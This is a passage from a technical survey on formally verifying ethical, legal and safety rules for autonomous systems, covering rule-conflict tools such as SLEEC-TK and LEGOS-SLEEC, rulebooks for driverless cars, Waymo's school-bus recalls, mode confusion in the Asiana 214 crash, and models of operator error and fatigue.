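The experts in Getir Yaman and colleagues' study liked working in pairs because the problems in a large set of rules overwhelmed them. The developers of LEGOS-SLEEC have since improved its interface and diagnoses, and *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) reports a trial of the changes with four stakeholders.

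### Checking the design

Once the rules are consistent, engineers can check a model of the robot against them. Ordinary refinement, where the rule must permit every trace of the design, is too strict for rules with measures. The process for Rule2 reads personNearby right after the camera starts, but the drone might check for people every second or get this information from another component. Ordinary refinement would treat each reading as an event, so it could reject the drone for checking for people at the wrong moment even if it always warned them in time.

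Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore compare only the events the rule mentions and their timing. At each of these events, the measures must have the same values in the design's trace and the rule's trace. The design can include other actions and extra readings. The check treats every measured value as true, so it can't detect that the robot has misheard someone's answer.

Their model of the drone satisfied Rule2 but broke Rule3. In the counterexample, the drone is filming with a person nearby and sounds its alarm. One second later its battery becomes critical and it flies home, which Rule3 forbids for five minutes. The rule is more at fault than the drone, since staying in the air on a failing battery could endanger the people below. The experts eventually adopted a version in which the ban applies only if the battery is charged, and the drone satisfies that version.

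The care robot's counterexample requires a design change. Calinescu and colleagues imagine that its engineers have mistakenly let it finish a task before responding to an emergency. The robot is fetching ingredients when the person falls. It abandons the task after three minutes and takes another two to get the person's assent and call for help, which exceeds the four minutes R3 allows in total.

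### Results from the two tools

Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five experts, with backgrounds in law, ethics, psychology and engineering, to write rules for the drone and for a robot that helps people dress. The researchers added some rules of their own and analysed the combined sets.

| | Drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
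| Rules after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The experts agreed that all the conflicts and redundancies were genuine. Only seven rules reached the final check, because the others involved capabilities the designs lacked. To test the language, the researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine such capabilities. The study therefore provides more evidence about finding defects in rules than about verifying robots.

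The dressing robot's failure came from two conflicting time limits. If the robot abandons a dressing attempt, the user has two minutes to agree to try again; otherwise, the robot calls support if the user assents. The robot was also meant to call support within one minute of a fall, but if it abandoned the dressing after the user fell, the first rule blocked that call for two minutes. An expert judged the one-minute limit too strict, and the proposed solution was to relax it.

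Read as ordinary English, however, the dressing rule doesn't forbid a call for help after a fall. The ban arises because the process blocks other events while it waits. It would be safer to change the dressing rule than to delay help. Under the definition of a conflict, two rules are compatible as long as some event can still happen, even if that event is up to the user. The earlier search for conflicts presumably didn't flag this rule and the rule about falls because the user could still end the wait by agreeing to try again, but a robot can't count on someone lying on the floor to do that.

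The pairwise method skips pairs of rules that have no event in common, which left 49 of the dressing robot's 210 pairs to check. On a large server, checking the rules for conflicts and redundancies took up to 2,300 seconds, or about 38 minutes. Longer deadlines add more tocks, and the measures can change at each one. With every deadline eight times as long, the redundancy check on all 21 rules did not finish within six hours. Checking the drone's design against its two rules took 14 seconds, and checking the dressing robot's design against four of its rules took 863 seconds.

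Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including care robots, a forest-protection drone and a driver-attention monitor. The nine systems had 233 rules in total, between 15 and 39 each, and the tool analysed each set of rules in less than a minute on a laptop. Feng and colleagues did not compare its detection rate with SLEEC-TK's because the two tools define defects differently.

| Defect | Genuine cases |
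|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 |
| Redundancy | 8 |
| Insufficiency | 38 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 |

These figures add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The tool also raised six false alarms, all from concerns that people had written too broadly. There were no vacuous conflicts, probably because the stakeholders had already reviewed the rules by hand. The situational conflicts that remained arose only under particular conditions, which makes them hard for people to spot.

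More than half of the defects were insufficiencies, which checking pairs of rules for conflicts cannot detect. Accordingly, about 60% of stakeholders' changes added rules. The method found each insufficiency because someone had written down the relevant concern, so it offers no protection in situations nobody foresaw.

The evidence that people find the tool helpful is weaker, because the stakeholders were also co-authors. Feng and colleagues kept these stakeholders separate from the co-authors who developed the method, and left a controlled study for future work.

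### Help from language models

Both tools treat event names as arbitrary symbols. Suppose one rule requires a device to mute its notifications when its battery is low, and another requires it to send the user a warning in the same situation. A person can see the problem at once, but the tools find no conflict because their input does not specify that a muted device cannot deliver a warning.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to supply such missing relations. The model looks for pairs of events that contradict each other, are the same, or always occur in a fixed order, and it must give a reason before each answer. A program then removes answers that are logically inconsistent with the rest, and stakeholders confirm or reject what remains. GPT-4 identified the contradiction in the battery example.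 With five stakeholders who were not engineers, checking and revising ended after one to three rounds.

The human review is essential because the program can only detect answers that contradict one another. If the model's answers about what an event means are consistent but wrong, they pass the filter, and the tools may then report a false conflict or miss a real one.

Language models can also explain the results. In one example, a rule requires a robot to call support within two minutes of a fall, and another forbids the call for two minutes if the emergency level is low. FDR's counterexample is a bare list of events, including the fall, two readings of the emergency level and a series of tocks, which mark the passage of time. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents SLEEC-LLM, which describes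 the scenario in plain language and suggests two ways to resolve the conflict.

They tested it with two small groups of experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology. Each group had up to 25 minutes to repair a set of four rules with the tool, then up to 25 minutes to repair a different set without it. With the tool, both groups resolved all four problems, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25, an average of about 4.7 minutes per problem. Without it, each group resolved only two, an average of 12.5 minutes per problem. Two groups are too few to measure the benefit reliably, and both used the tool first, so tiredness may have slowed them later. Participants also reported that some of the tool's suggestions contained syntax errors.

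The experiment measured whether the repaired rules were free of conflicts and redundancies, not whether they were good rules. In the example of the fall, deleting either rule removes the conflict, so FDR would accept either repair. But if the experts delete the first rule, the robot no longer has to call support after a fall, however serious. If they delete the second, it has to call even after a harmless stumble.

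## Rules weighed while the system runs

If the experts delete either rule about falls, the robot will eventually encounter a fall for which that rule was right. Some researchers conclude that no list of rules written in advance fits every situation. They think an autonomous system has to choose among imperfect options while it operates, and that engineers should verify how it makes that choice.

### What traffic law leaves open

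Traffic law is a demanding test of this view because lawmakers try to make it precise, so that road users can coordinate within seconds. Most Dutch traffic regulations state concrete duties, but some of their terms are open-textured, meaning that how they apply depends on circumstances the drafters did not list. For example, drivers must keep right as much as possible, stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to do so reasonably, and use the hard shoulder of a motorway only in an emergency. People apply such terms with common sense, but someone has to choose the test a program uses to apply them.

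The rules also conflict. Dutch law forbids drivers to block a junction and requires them to obey a police officer who tells them to stop there. The regulations give the officer priority in this case. But it was unclear from the regulations whether the ordinary rules on giving way prevail over a separate duty on drivers who reverse, turn or change lanes, until the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the separate duty prevails.

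Other exceptions are too general to list. Dutch law lets a driver go through a red light if necessary to get a wounded person to hospital, because a general principle excuses offences that protect a legitimate interest. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) reports that German law, which is stricter, did not allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even to save a life, because they would endanger someone else.

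A car cannot avoid these problems by always being cautious. Google once capped the speed of its self-driving cars at 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit, and Californian police stopped one that was driving at 24 mph and holding up the cars behind it. California law forbids driving slowly enough to impede normal traffic, unless safety requires the low speed.

Logic can handle part of the weighing of rules. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes an earlier system that encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, and judged in simulated scenarios whether a car could safely overtake. That system also modelled the car's surroundings, whereas the 2022 paper keeps the rules separate from the gathering of knowledge about the road, which makes the rules simpler to implement. But someone still has to supply the facts, including whether a situation counts as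 an emergency.

### An agent that has reasons

*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) proposes giving the important choices to a separate program called a rational agent. The agent has long-term goals, intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing), and explicit beliefs, which may be wrong. Its programmers write plans that link these to actions. For example, a car's agent might have the plan "if the goal is to reach the destination, and I believe that my lane is blocked and the oncoming lane is clear, then pass the obstruction". Ordinary control software does the steering and braking.

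This division makes the agent easier to check. The control software works with continuous quantities such as speed, but it gives the agent only yes-or-no information, such as whether the lane is blocked. A model checker can then run the agent's actual program through all its possible executions, with an environment that may supply any input. It tests each execution against a formula about what the agent believes and does. With B for "the agent believes", a basic safety requirement is

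□(choose(p) → ¬B unsafe(p))

In words, the agent never chooses a plan p that it believes to be unsafe. The proof covers the agent's choices, not their effects, because no model of the real world is exact. A car can therefore satisfy the formula and still hit a cyclist it failed to detect, but it violates the formula if it detects the cyclist, believes that driving on is unsafe and drives on anyway. Fisher, Dennis and Webster compare this to how we judge people, whom we consider careful if they competently choose the safest option they can see.

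Sometimes every option breaks a rule. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, address systems that must decide whether to obey a rule at all. Their solution is to rank the possible violations and have the agent choose the least serious. If worst(p) is the rank of the most serious violation that the agent expects from plan p, a simple version of the requirement is

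□(choose(p) → for every available plan q, worst(p) ≤ worst(q))

The words "available" and "expects" limit what the proof establishes. If nobody has written a plan for waiting ten seconds and trying again, the agent can satisfy the requirement by choosing the better of two bad plans. The proof also takes the ranking as given.

A related design adds a "governor" to an existing robot. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* by Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), a "consequence engine" predicts the likely outcome of each action the robot could take, and safety and ethical rules then determine which action is selected. Engineers can verify the selection, but a wrong prediction can still lead to the wrong action.

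### When breaking a rule may be right

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers, because an agent that weighs every rule at every moment would be hard to predict. The reactions layer handles low-level control, such as staying in lane. The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as stopping at a red light. The principles layer contains more abstract statements, often prioritized, for situations where the rules conflict or give no good answer. A car might need this layer to decide to drive briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash.

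Fisher and colleagues also break certification down by layer, and argue that an assessor sometimes needs to know why a system acted as well as what it did. Suppose two cars exceed the same speed limit by the same amount. One has a wrong belief about the limit, while the other believes that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. The first needs better maps or sensors. For the second, the assessor has to decide whether the judgement was acceptable, and a recording of the car's speed doesn't help with that decision.

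If the condition for moving from rules to principles is too narrow, a car may wait for hours behind a broken-down van, but if it is too broad, the car can set aside any rule that gets in its way. Engineers can check that the condition works as written, but Fisher and colleagues leave it to others to say what makes a decision good.

### A blocked lane and a solid line

Rulebooks make the weighing of rules explicit. Andrea Censi and colleagues at the driverless-car company nuTonomy introduced them in 2019. Each rule in a rulebook gives every possible run of the car a score, which is zero if the run complies and higher the worse the violation. The designers also rank the rules, though they may leave some pairs unranked. Runs then compare as follows:

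Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some higher-ranked rule.

Suppose a van has broken down in a narrow street with a solid line along the middle, and its driver is standing beside it. A driverless car behind the van could wait half an hour for the tow truck, squeeze past within its own lane, or cross the line as soon as the oncoming lane is clear. The designers have ranked three rules, with the most important first:

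| Rule | Score | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1 metre away from people | Metres too close | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Do not block the road for more than 30 seconds | Seconds over | 1,770 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not cross a solid line | Metres driven over it | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Squeezing past scores worse than both other options on the first rule. On the second rule, crossing the line scores better than waiting, so the car crosses, even though crossing scores worse on the third. If the designers swapped the last two rules, the car would wait for the tow truck, because staying off even one metre of the wrong side of the line would take priority over avoiding any delay, however long. If they left those two rules unranked, neither waiting nor crossing would rank above the other, and the car would need another way to decide.

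Before a tool can score a rule, the rule needs an exact meaning, which temporal logic can supply. The ban on crossing a solid line is □¬cross_line. A rule against passing a school bus while its stop signals are active is

□(signals_active → ¬pass_bus)

Both are safety properties, so a recording of one drive is enough to show a violation. In 2020, Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich translated German motorway rules into temporal logic and applied them to recorded motorway traffic. They used court decisions as well as the road traffic regulations, because the regulations leave many details open.

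### Stopped school buses

A ranking that suits the broken-down van can be dangerous elsewhere. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began stopping for school buses and then driving on while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were out. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The company had designed its cars not to impede priority vehicles, which include school buses. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, some cars that had stopped for a bus determined that they might be impeding it or another priority vehicle, and moved on to clear the road.

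In effect, the cars ranked "do not impede" above "stay stopped for a school bus". The feature behind this ranking predated the August release but caused this behaviour only once the predictions changed, so earlier road tests could easily have missed it. The kind of check that Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose allows any combination of beliefs, including a car that believes both that the bus's signals are active and that it is blocking the bus. Such a check could have exposed the wrong priority before the release, provided that the decision-making software was separate enough to analyse.

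Waymo reversed the priority and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation. That rate is a weak measure of how well the cars followed the rule, because there was no school bus in sight for most of those miles. The number of citations per stopped school bus the cars met would be more useful.

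Waymo filed a formal recall in December and said it believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). A letter listing 19 incidents had asked Waymo to stop operating at school pick-up and drop-off times, and NHTSA had also asked whether it had done so.

In a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, the immediate trigger was instead a remote assistant's wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove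 past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so a car that learned the rule by imitating that morning's traffic would have learned to pass stopped school buses.

A car that ranks its rules correctly can still break one if it accepts a false answer about the facts. An agent that relied on the assistant's answer would satisfy a requirement about its beliefs and still break Texas law. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

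In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether Waymo's fix for school-bus violations was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

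Motorway construction zones, like school buses, have caused difficulty. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because they might enter closed construction zones and continue at speed. NHTSA says the company restricted motorway driving while it developed a remedy, which is to include better detection of these zones. As in the January case, a car has to recognise the situation before ranking rules can help.

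### Rules that change during operation

Some systems weigh fixed rules as they run, while others also let people change the rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes an enforcer, a program that wraps around a robot, compares the robot's situation with a formal model of the rules, and corrects the robot's behaviour. In its example, a robot works in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. When a patient stops exercising, the robot normally waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them to continue. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they are and what they want to do. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. As in the York language, the last condition that holds determines the response.

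Each rule can apply in a particular setting, such as training or mealtimes. Staff can add or remove rules without redesigning the robot, but a new rule can conflict with the old ones, so the consistency checks have to be repeated whenever the set changes. In tests with nine rules, in simulation and on a real robot, the enforcer added negligible delay.

A change can also interrupt a task already under way. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a system is monitoring a patient's vital signs outdoors when the patient limits consent to partial tracking. The new consent forbids the current activity, but stopping it would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient, so the controller gets stuck. LEGOS-SLEEC found this conflict in the written rules, so designers can decide in advance how the system should end or replace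 a task when consent changes. Calinescu and colleagues add that a system that generates new code during operation must also take the rules into account when it does so.

### Conditions that hold by degrees

Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic to help a care robot apply the open-textured terms in the curtain rule, "dressed" and "highly distressed". To decide whether someone is dressed, the robot adds up scores for the clothes they are wearing. In one example, a top scores 0.4 and trousers or a skirt 0.5, which together exceed the user's threshold of 0.8.

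Distress is more complicated. The robot rates the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature on overlapping scales, so a heart rate can be partly "medium" and partly "high". Each fuzzy rule i links a combination of ratings to a typical distress level Dᵢ, which is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The rule's weight wᵢ is the degree to which its least satisfied condition holds. The overall level is the weighted average

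D* = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In the example, D* is 0.635. This is above the chosen threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed.

Assadi and Inverardi interpret values above 0.6 as mainly high distress, but their formula can also give such values when medium distress has more weight. If only medium and high rules apply, for example, weights of 0.55 for medium and 0.45 for high give 0.635. With only these rules, the robot opens the curtains as soon as the high rules have more than a third of the total weight. Setting the threshold at 0.6 is therefore an ethical decision, though not obviously one, about when to override someone's privacy. People can inspect and change the threshold, but the method has not been tested on users, and a high heart rate may come from exercise instead of distress.

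### Asking a person to decide

A system can also pass a conflict to its operator or user. This works best when the person understands the choice and has time to answer. A care robot can ask a patient being monitored outdoors whether they would rather go inside or pause the monitoring, but a car in the path of an oncoming lorry cannot wait for advice. Designers therefore need to specify a time limit and a safe default, such as staying stopped, in case no answer arrives. They should also distinguish questions about values from questions about facts. The user has authority over their own privacy, but a remote assistant's answer about flashing lights can be wrong, so the system should compare it with its own sensor data.

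If asking the user would take too long or happen too often, the system could predict the answer. *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, 2018) presents a model that resolves conflicts between commitments about sharing a person's location by choosing the one that best supports the user's values. In a study with 396 people, information about values, how recent a commitment was and the type of norm significantly improved the model's predictions. This result is more encouraging for everyday choices about location, where a user can correct a mistake, than for predicting whether a patient would accept medication, where a wrong prediction could override a refusal.

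### The case for fixed rules

Researchers who prefer fixed rules reply that people should settle such conflicts before the system meets them. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, consider a care robot whose user does not want to take their medication. Respecting the user's autonomy conflicts with preventing harm, and the right course depends partly on whether the medication is critical. Stakeholders decide in advance what the robot should do, and engineers write their decision as a rule with defeaters. The robot carries out the rule, but in the researchers' view "it is not the agent that makes the moral choice".

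Defeaters can also express many priorities between rules. Dutch drivers must keep right except in a motorway traffic jam, and an officer's instructions override both rules. In the style of the York language, this becomes "when Driving then KeepRight unless trafficJam unless officerInstructs then ObeyOfficer". The van's rule could similarly forbid crossing a solid line unless the lane has been blocked for 30 seconds and the oncoming lane is clear.

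A rule with listed conditions is easier to audit than a choice made at run time. An investigator can check it from a recording of what the car did and whether those conditions held. Checking a choice made with a rulebook also requires the options the car evaluated, the score it predicted for each, and the ranking. Even then, the record may look faultless if the car never evaluated an option such as waiting.

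Fixed rules are weak because somebody must think of each exception. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 possible situations, while a ranking of ten rules fits on one page and gives an answer in most of them. Dutch law's general exception for danger is even harder to write as a fixed rule, because it specifies no condition that a programmer could add after "unless". But a short ranking can produce bad answers that are hard to notice, as Waymo's did when the software classified the car as blocking a school bus.

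The better choice therefore depends on the rule. A driver has almost no good reason to pass a school bus that is loading children, so a fixed ban that no ranking can override is safer and easier to check. The rule against crossing solid lines needs more flexibility, because obstructions vary and waiting can be dangerous. Designers can still do much of the weighing beforehand. In *Designing value aligned autonomous vehicles*, Rakow (2025) proposes searching for conflicts between values during design and using them to refine the ranking of values, the car's behaviour and the limits of what it may decide alone. For the van, that search would include the case where a school bus is blocking the lane.

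## The operator as part of the system that is verified

The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin acted on a remote assistant's wrong answer. Checking only the car's software treats that answer as an input, and reviewing only the assistant's work doesn't cover how the car responds to a mistake. Many researchers who study how people use automated machines therefore hold that safety, explainability and rule compliance are properties of the person and the machine together. They add a model of the operator to the model of the machine and check the two as one system. On this view, the same software can pass with one operator and fail with another who was trained differently.

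### Mode confusion

Most automated machines have modes, which determine how they respond to a given input. Mode confusion occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode the machine is in.

Mode confusion played a part in the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the Boeing 777 was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. The aircraft started to climb instead, because it was below the altitude set in the autopilot. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This also switched the autothrottle, which can adjust the engines to maintain speed, to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. At about 200 feet they realized they were too low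 and too slow, but they did not try to abort the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. It hit a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

According to KQED, Asiana said the pilots had reasonably believed that the autothrottle would keep the plane flying fast enough. The NTSB found that the crew had mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, and failed to monitor their speed. It said the contributing factors included fatigue and the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

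### Searching for confusion in advance

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), give a method for finding mode confusions at the design stage. They compose a model of the machine with the operator's simplified model of it, which comes from manuals, training and the display. They also list which differences between modes matter for the operator's task. They then search for situations where the operator expects one mode and the machine is in another.

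Suppose the firefighting drone has three flight modes, but its screen has only two labels:

| Mode | Who steers | Brakes for people | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | The drone | Yes | "AUTO" |
| Assist | The operator | Yes | "MANUAL" |
| Direct | The operator | No | "MANUAL" |

Moving the control stick takes the drone from Auto to Assist. If the operator then pushes the stick all the way, the drone switches to Direct, because its designers took a hard push as a sign of an emergency. A button returns it to Auto from either other mode. The training course mentions only the two labels and teaches operators that the drone brakes for people under both.

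Each state of the combined system is a pair (m, u), where m is the drone's actual mode and u is the mode the operator has in mind. The search starts with both in automatic flight and tries every possible action. Each action changes m according to the drone's design and u according to the operator's training. An event that the operator cannot observe would change only m. For this task, the pair is an error state if

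brakes(m) ≠ brakes expected in u

The search finds an error state after two actions:

| Operator's action | Actual mode | Screen | What the operator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Auto | "AUTO" | The drone steers and brakes |
| Moves the stick | Assist | "MANUAL" | The operator steers, the drone brakes |
| Pushes the stick all the way | Direct | "MANUAL" | The operator steers, the drone brakes |

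In the last row, the screen shows what the operator expects, so nothing prompts them to correct their belief. The method also flags the second row as a "restricting" state, because the operator doesn't know that a hard push can change the mode. The opposite defect is an "augmenting" state, in which the operator expects a change that the machine does not allow.

Designers could add a third label or put Direct on a separate switch. They could also leave the drone as it is and teach operators that a hard push turns off the braking. That training would let the combined system pass the check, but someone who took over in mid-flight would still see "MANUAL" and be unable to tell which mode the drone was in. A label does not guarantee safety either, since the 777 crew missed the change in autothrottle mode even though it was displayed.

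Degani and Heymann's method is an early formal test of whether an interface gives its user enough information. It can reject a design that the knowledge-based definition of explainability would accept. A perfect reasoner who knows the drone's whole design and remembers pushing the stick knows that the braking is off. The composed model contains an error because its operator knows only what the course covered.

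Verifying a user interface can reveal gaps in the operator's manual. In *Formal Verification of a Space System's User Interface with the IVY workbench*, Campos, Sousa and colleagues modelled the screens that ground staff use to test and prepare a Brazilian satellite launcher. They built the model from the operations manual and used a model checker to test whether the screens gave proper feedback. In doing so, they found that the manual left out information about the system.

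### Procedures and slips

The operator in the drone example misunderstands the machine but always performs the intended action. Real operators also press the wrong key or skip a step. The simplest way to cover such slips is to let the modelled operator do anything the interface accepts. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) points out that many systems then automatically fail verification, because a pilot, for example, can always crash an aircraft. Other researchers derive the operator's behaviour from a model of goals, beliefs and knowledge. Such a model can reproduce familiar slips, such as achieving the main goal and forgetting the remaining steps, but not slips caused by mental processes it leaves out.

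Bolton and colleagues start instead from task models, which human-factors engineers already write when they design procedures and training. A task model divides a procedure into activities and then into smaller activities, down to single actions such as pressing a key. Each activity can have conditions for starting, repeating and finishing. The model also specifies whether the parts of an activity come in a fixed order, in any order or as alternatives.

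Software translates the task model into input for a model checker. To generate errors, it replaces each action with a small structure that lets the operator perform the action, skip it, repeat it or perform any other available action. A counter limits each run to n errors.

They tried this on a radiation therapy machine modelled loosely on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. Its X-ray mode uses about 100 times the beam current of its electron mode, so a part called a spreader must be in place to weaken the beam and spread it evenly. The safety requirement is

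□¬(beam fires ∧ power at X-ray level ∧ spreader out of place)

The operator presses X or E to select a treatment, checks the data on the screen, presses Enter, waits for the beam to be ready and presses B to fire. If the data are wrong, the operator can press Up to go back.

With no errors allowed, the checker proved the requirement in 0.9 seconds after visiting 1,648 states. With one error allowed, it found a counterexample in 44 seconds. Suppose the patient needs electron treatment and the operator presses X by mistake. The operator notices the mistake, goes back and presses E. The spreader moves out of the way, but the power takes a moment to fall. If the operator confirms and fires before it has fallen, the patient receives the X-ray beam without the spreader. Every action after the first wrong key follows the procedure. Bolton and colleagues then changed the design so that the problem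 could not occur.

The computation needed for the check grows roughly exponentially with the number of errors allowed. In one benchmark, the procedure had only two actions, but the operator could choose from 16 actions and make up to eight errors. The check exceeded the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. Analysts can therefore rule out failures from a few errors but usually not from many. The method also leaves out timing errors, such as starting an action too early or too late.

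Bolton, Molinaro and Houser report in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* that the computation required grows only linearly for methods that generate errors from lapses of attention. But when researchers applied both approaches to the radiation machine and a pain-medication pump, each missed failures that the other found. Their method generates errors according to where a person departs from the task, and it covers both sets of failures. It also found previously unknown failures in the firing procedures of an Apache helicopter.

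### Fatigue, attention and free choice

The number of errors needed to cause a failure is a poor measure of risk, because one common slip can matter more than three rare ones. Probabilistic models account for how likely each action is. Chakraborty and colleagues describe work in which Lestingi and others modelled people and service robots as hybrid automata, which combine separate states, such as walking and resting, with continuous quantities, such as fatigue. Bersani and colleagues' hospital robot is based on the same type of model.

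A common model measures fatigue F on a scale from 0 to 1:

while working: F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−λt)

while resting: F(t) = F₀e^(−μt)

Here F₀ is the fatigue at the start of the period, and λ and μ are the rates at which the person tires and recovers. Someone who starts fresh with λ = 0.02 per minute reaches 0.45 after half an hour of work, while someone who tires twice as fast reaches 0.70. If the mission must keep fatigue below 0.6, the same robot and plan succeed with the first person and fail with the second.

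The operator model also needs a separate state for attention. Suppose an operator misses one in ten of the drone's requests to confirm a fire, and the drone makes each request up to three times. If the misses are independent, the operator misses all three requests in only one case in a thousand. But if the misses happen because the operator spends a tenth of the time landing another aircraft and sees nothing else, all three requests fail in one case in ten. The average miss rate for a single request is the same in both situations, so an engineer who measured only that rate could underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

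Free choice is harder to represent. A patient may follow the robot, stop to talk or walk away. In a Markov decision process, a model that combines choices with chance, the engineer can leave the patient's decision open. The checker then calculates the probability of success for the worst possible sequence of decisions:

min over all strategies s of P_s(the mission finishes within time τ)

If the patient may refuse to move, this minimum is zero, whatever the robot does. Giving each of the patient's decisions a probability, such as a 5% chance per minute of wandering off, produces a more useful figure, but someone has to estimate those probabilities from observations of similar patients. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* mentions an assisted-living scenario that researchers modelled as a Markov decision process and checked with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.

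### A cockpit assistant that learns from the pilot

In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025), Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues included the pilot when they verified a cockpit assistant for air taxis. Tall buildings can distort GPS signals, so the assistant compares the GPS position with those from a laser scanner and motion sensors. If a sensor looks unreliable, the assistant warns the pilot and recommends another, and the pilot accepts or rejects the warning. The assistant never warns about errors in the normal range and always warns about errors large enough to threaten safety. At two levels between these, it learns from the pilot's replies whether to warn. A coloured bar shows the pilot what it has learned, marking errors that will trigger a warning in red and the rest in green.

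The researchers wrote a contract for each component, stating what it guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. The pilot also has a contract, which includes answering each warning within a given time. A tool called AGREE then checks whether the contracts together imply the requirements on the whole system.

Next, the researchers let the modelled pilot ignore a warning, and two requirements failed. The first requires the pilot to respond. The second allows an unreliable sensor to stay in use only if the pilot has rejected the warning, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier. In the two-step counterexample, the assistant recommends a reliable sensor, the pilot does not reply, and the system keeps using the unreliable one.

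In the cockpit design, if the assistant gets no reply within five seconds, it can switch sensors itself, provided the error is within a safety threshold. Ganeriwala and colleagues report trying such switches in a flight simulator, but they do not report repeating the formal check with these switches included.

The contracts do not cover the learning algorithm. The researchers tested it with a scripted pilot, a program set to prefer a warning whenever the error reached a fixed level, and the assistant learned to match that preference. A human pilot might reject a warning because they were busy, and the assistant could then learn to give fewer warnings. The rule that the assistant must always warn about the largest errors limits the harm this could do.

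### Requirements for people and robots as a team

A contract for the pilot is only as complete as the list of what the team needs from each member. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and research papers into six categories with 21 subcategories. In a test on 448 requirements from other sources, 412 fitted the taxonomy.

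One subcategory contains ten requirements about notifying people of mode changes. The example given, from a NASA standard, requires a robot to notify the operator of mode changes in any safety-critical operation. This would forbid the drone from switching to Direct without telling the operator.

The collection has many more requirements about what robots should tell people than about what robots should know about people. The robot's data, status and modes are the subject of 51 requirements, while only 14 concern the person's status or performance. All five experts whom Mavridou and colleagues interviewed considered it essential to monitor human performance, but they thought it difficult because physical performance is easier to measure than intention or understanding. They also warned against requirements that assume people always comply.

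Chakraborty and colleagues based their November 2026 requirements for the dressing robot on a hazard analysis. It covered human errors in the dressing task and actions that the robot might omit, perform wrongly, or perform too early or too late. One hazard was that the user gets in the robot's way. The suggested remedies became three requirements: pause and remind the user to keep still, alert a user who moves out of range, and stop in an emergency. The first was identical to a requirement from a different stage of dressing, so the researchers counted the two as one.

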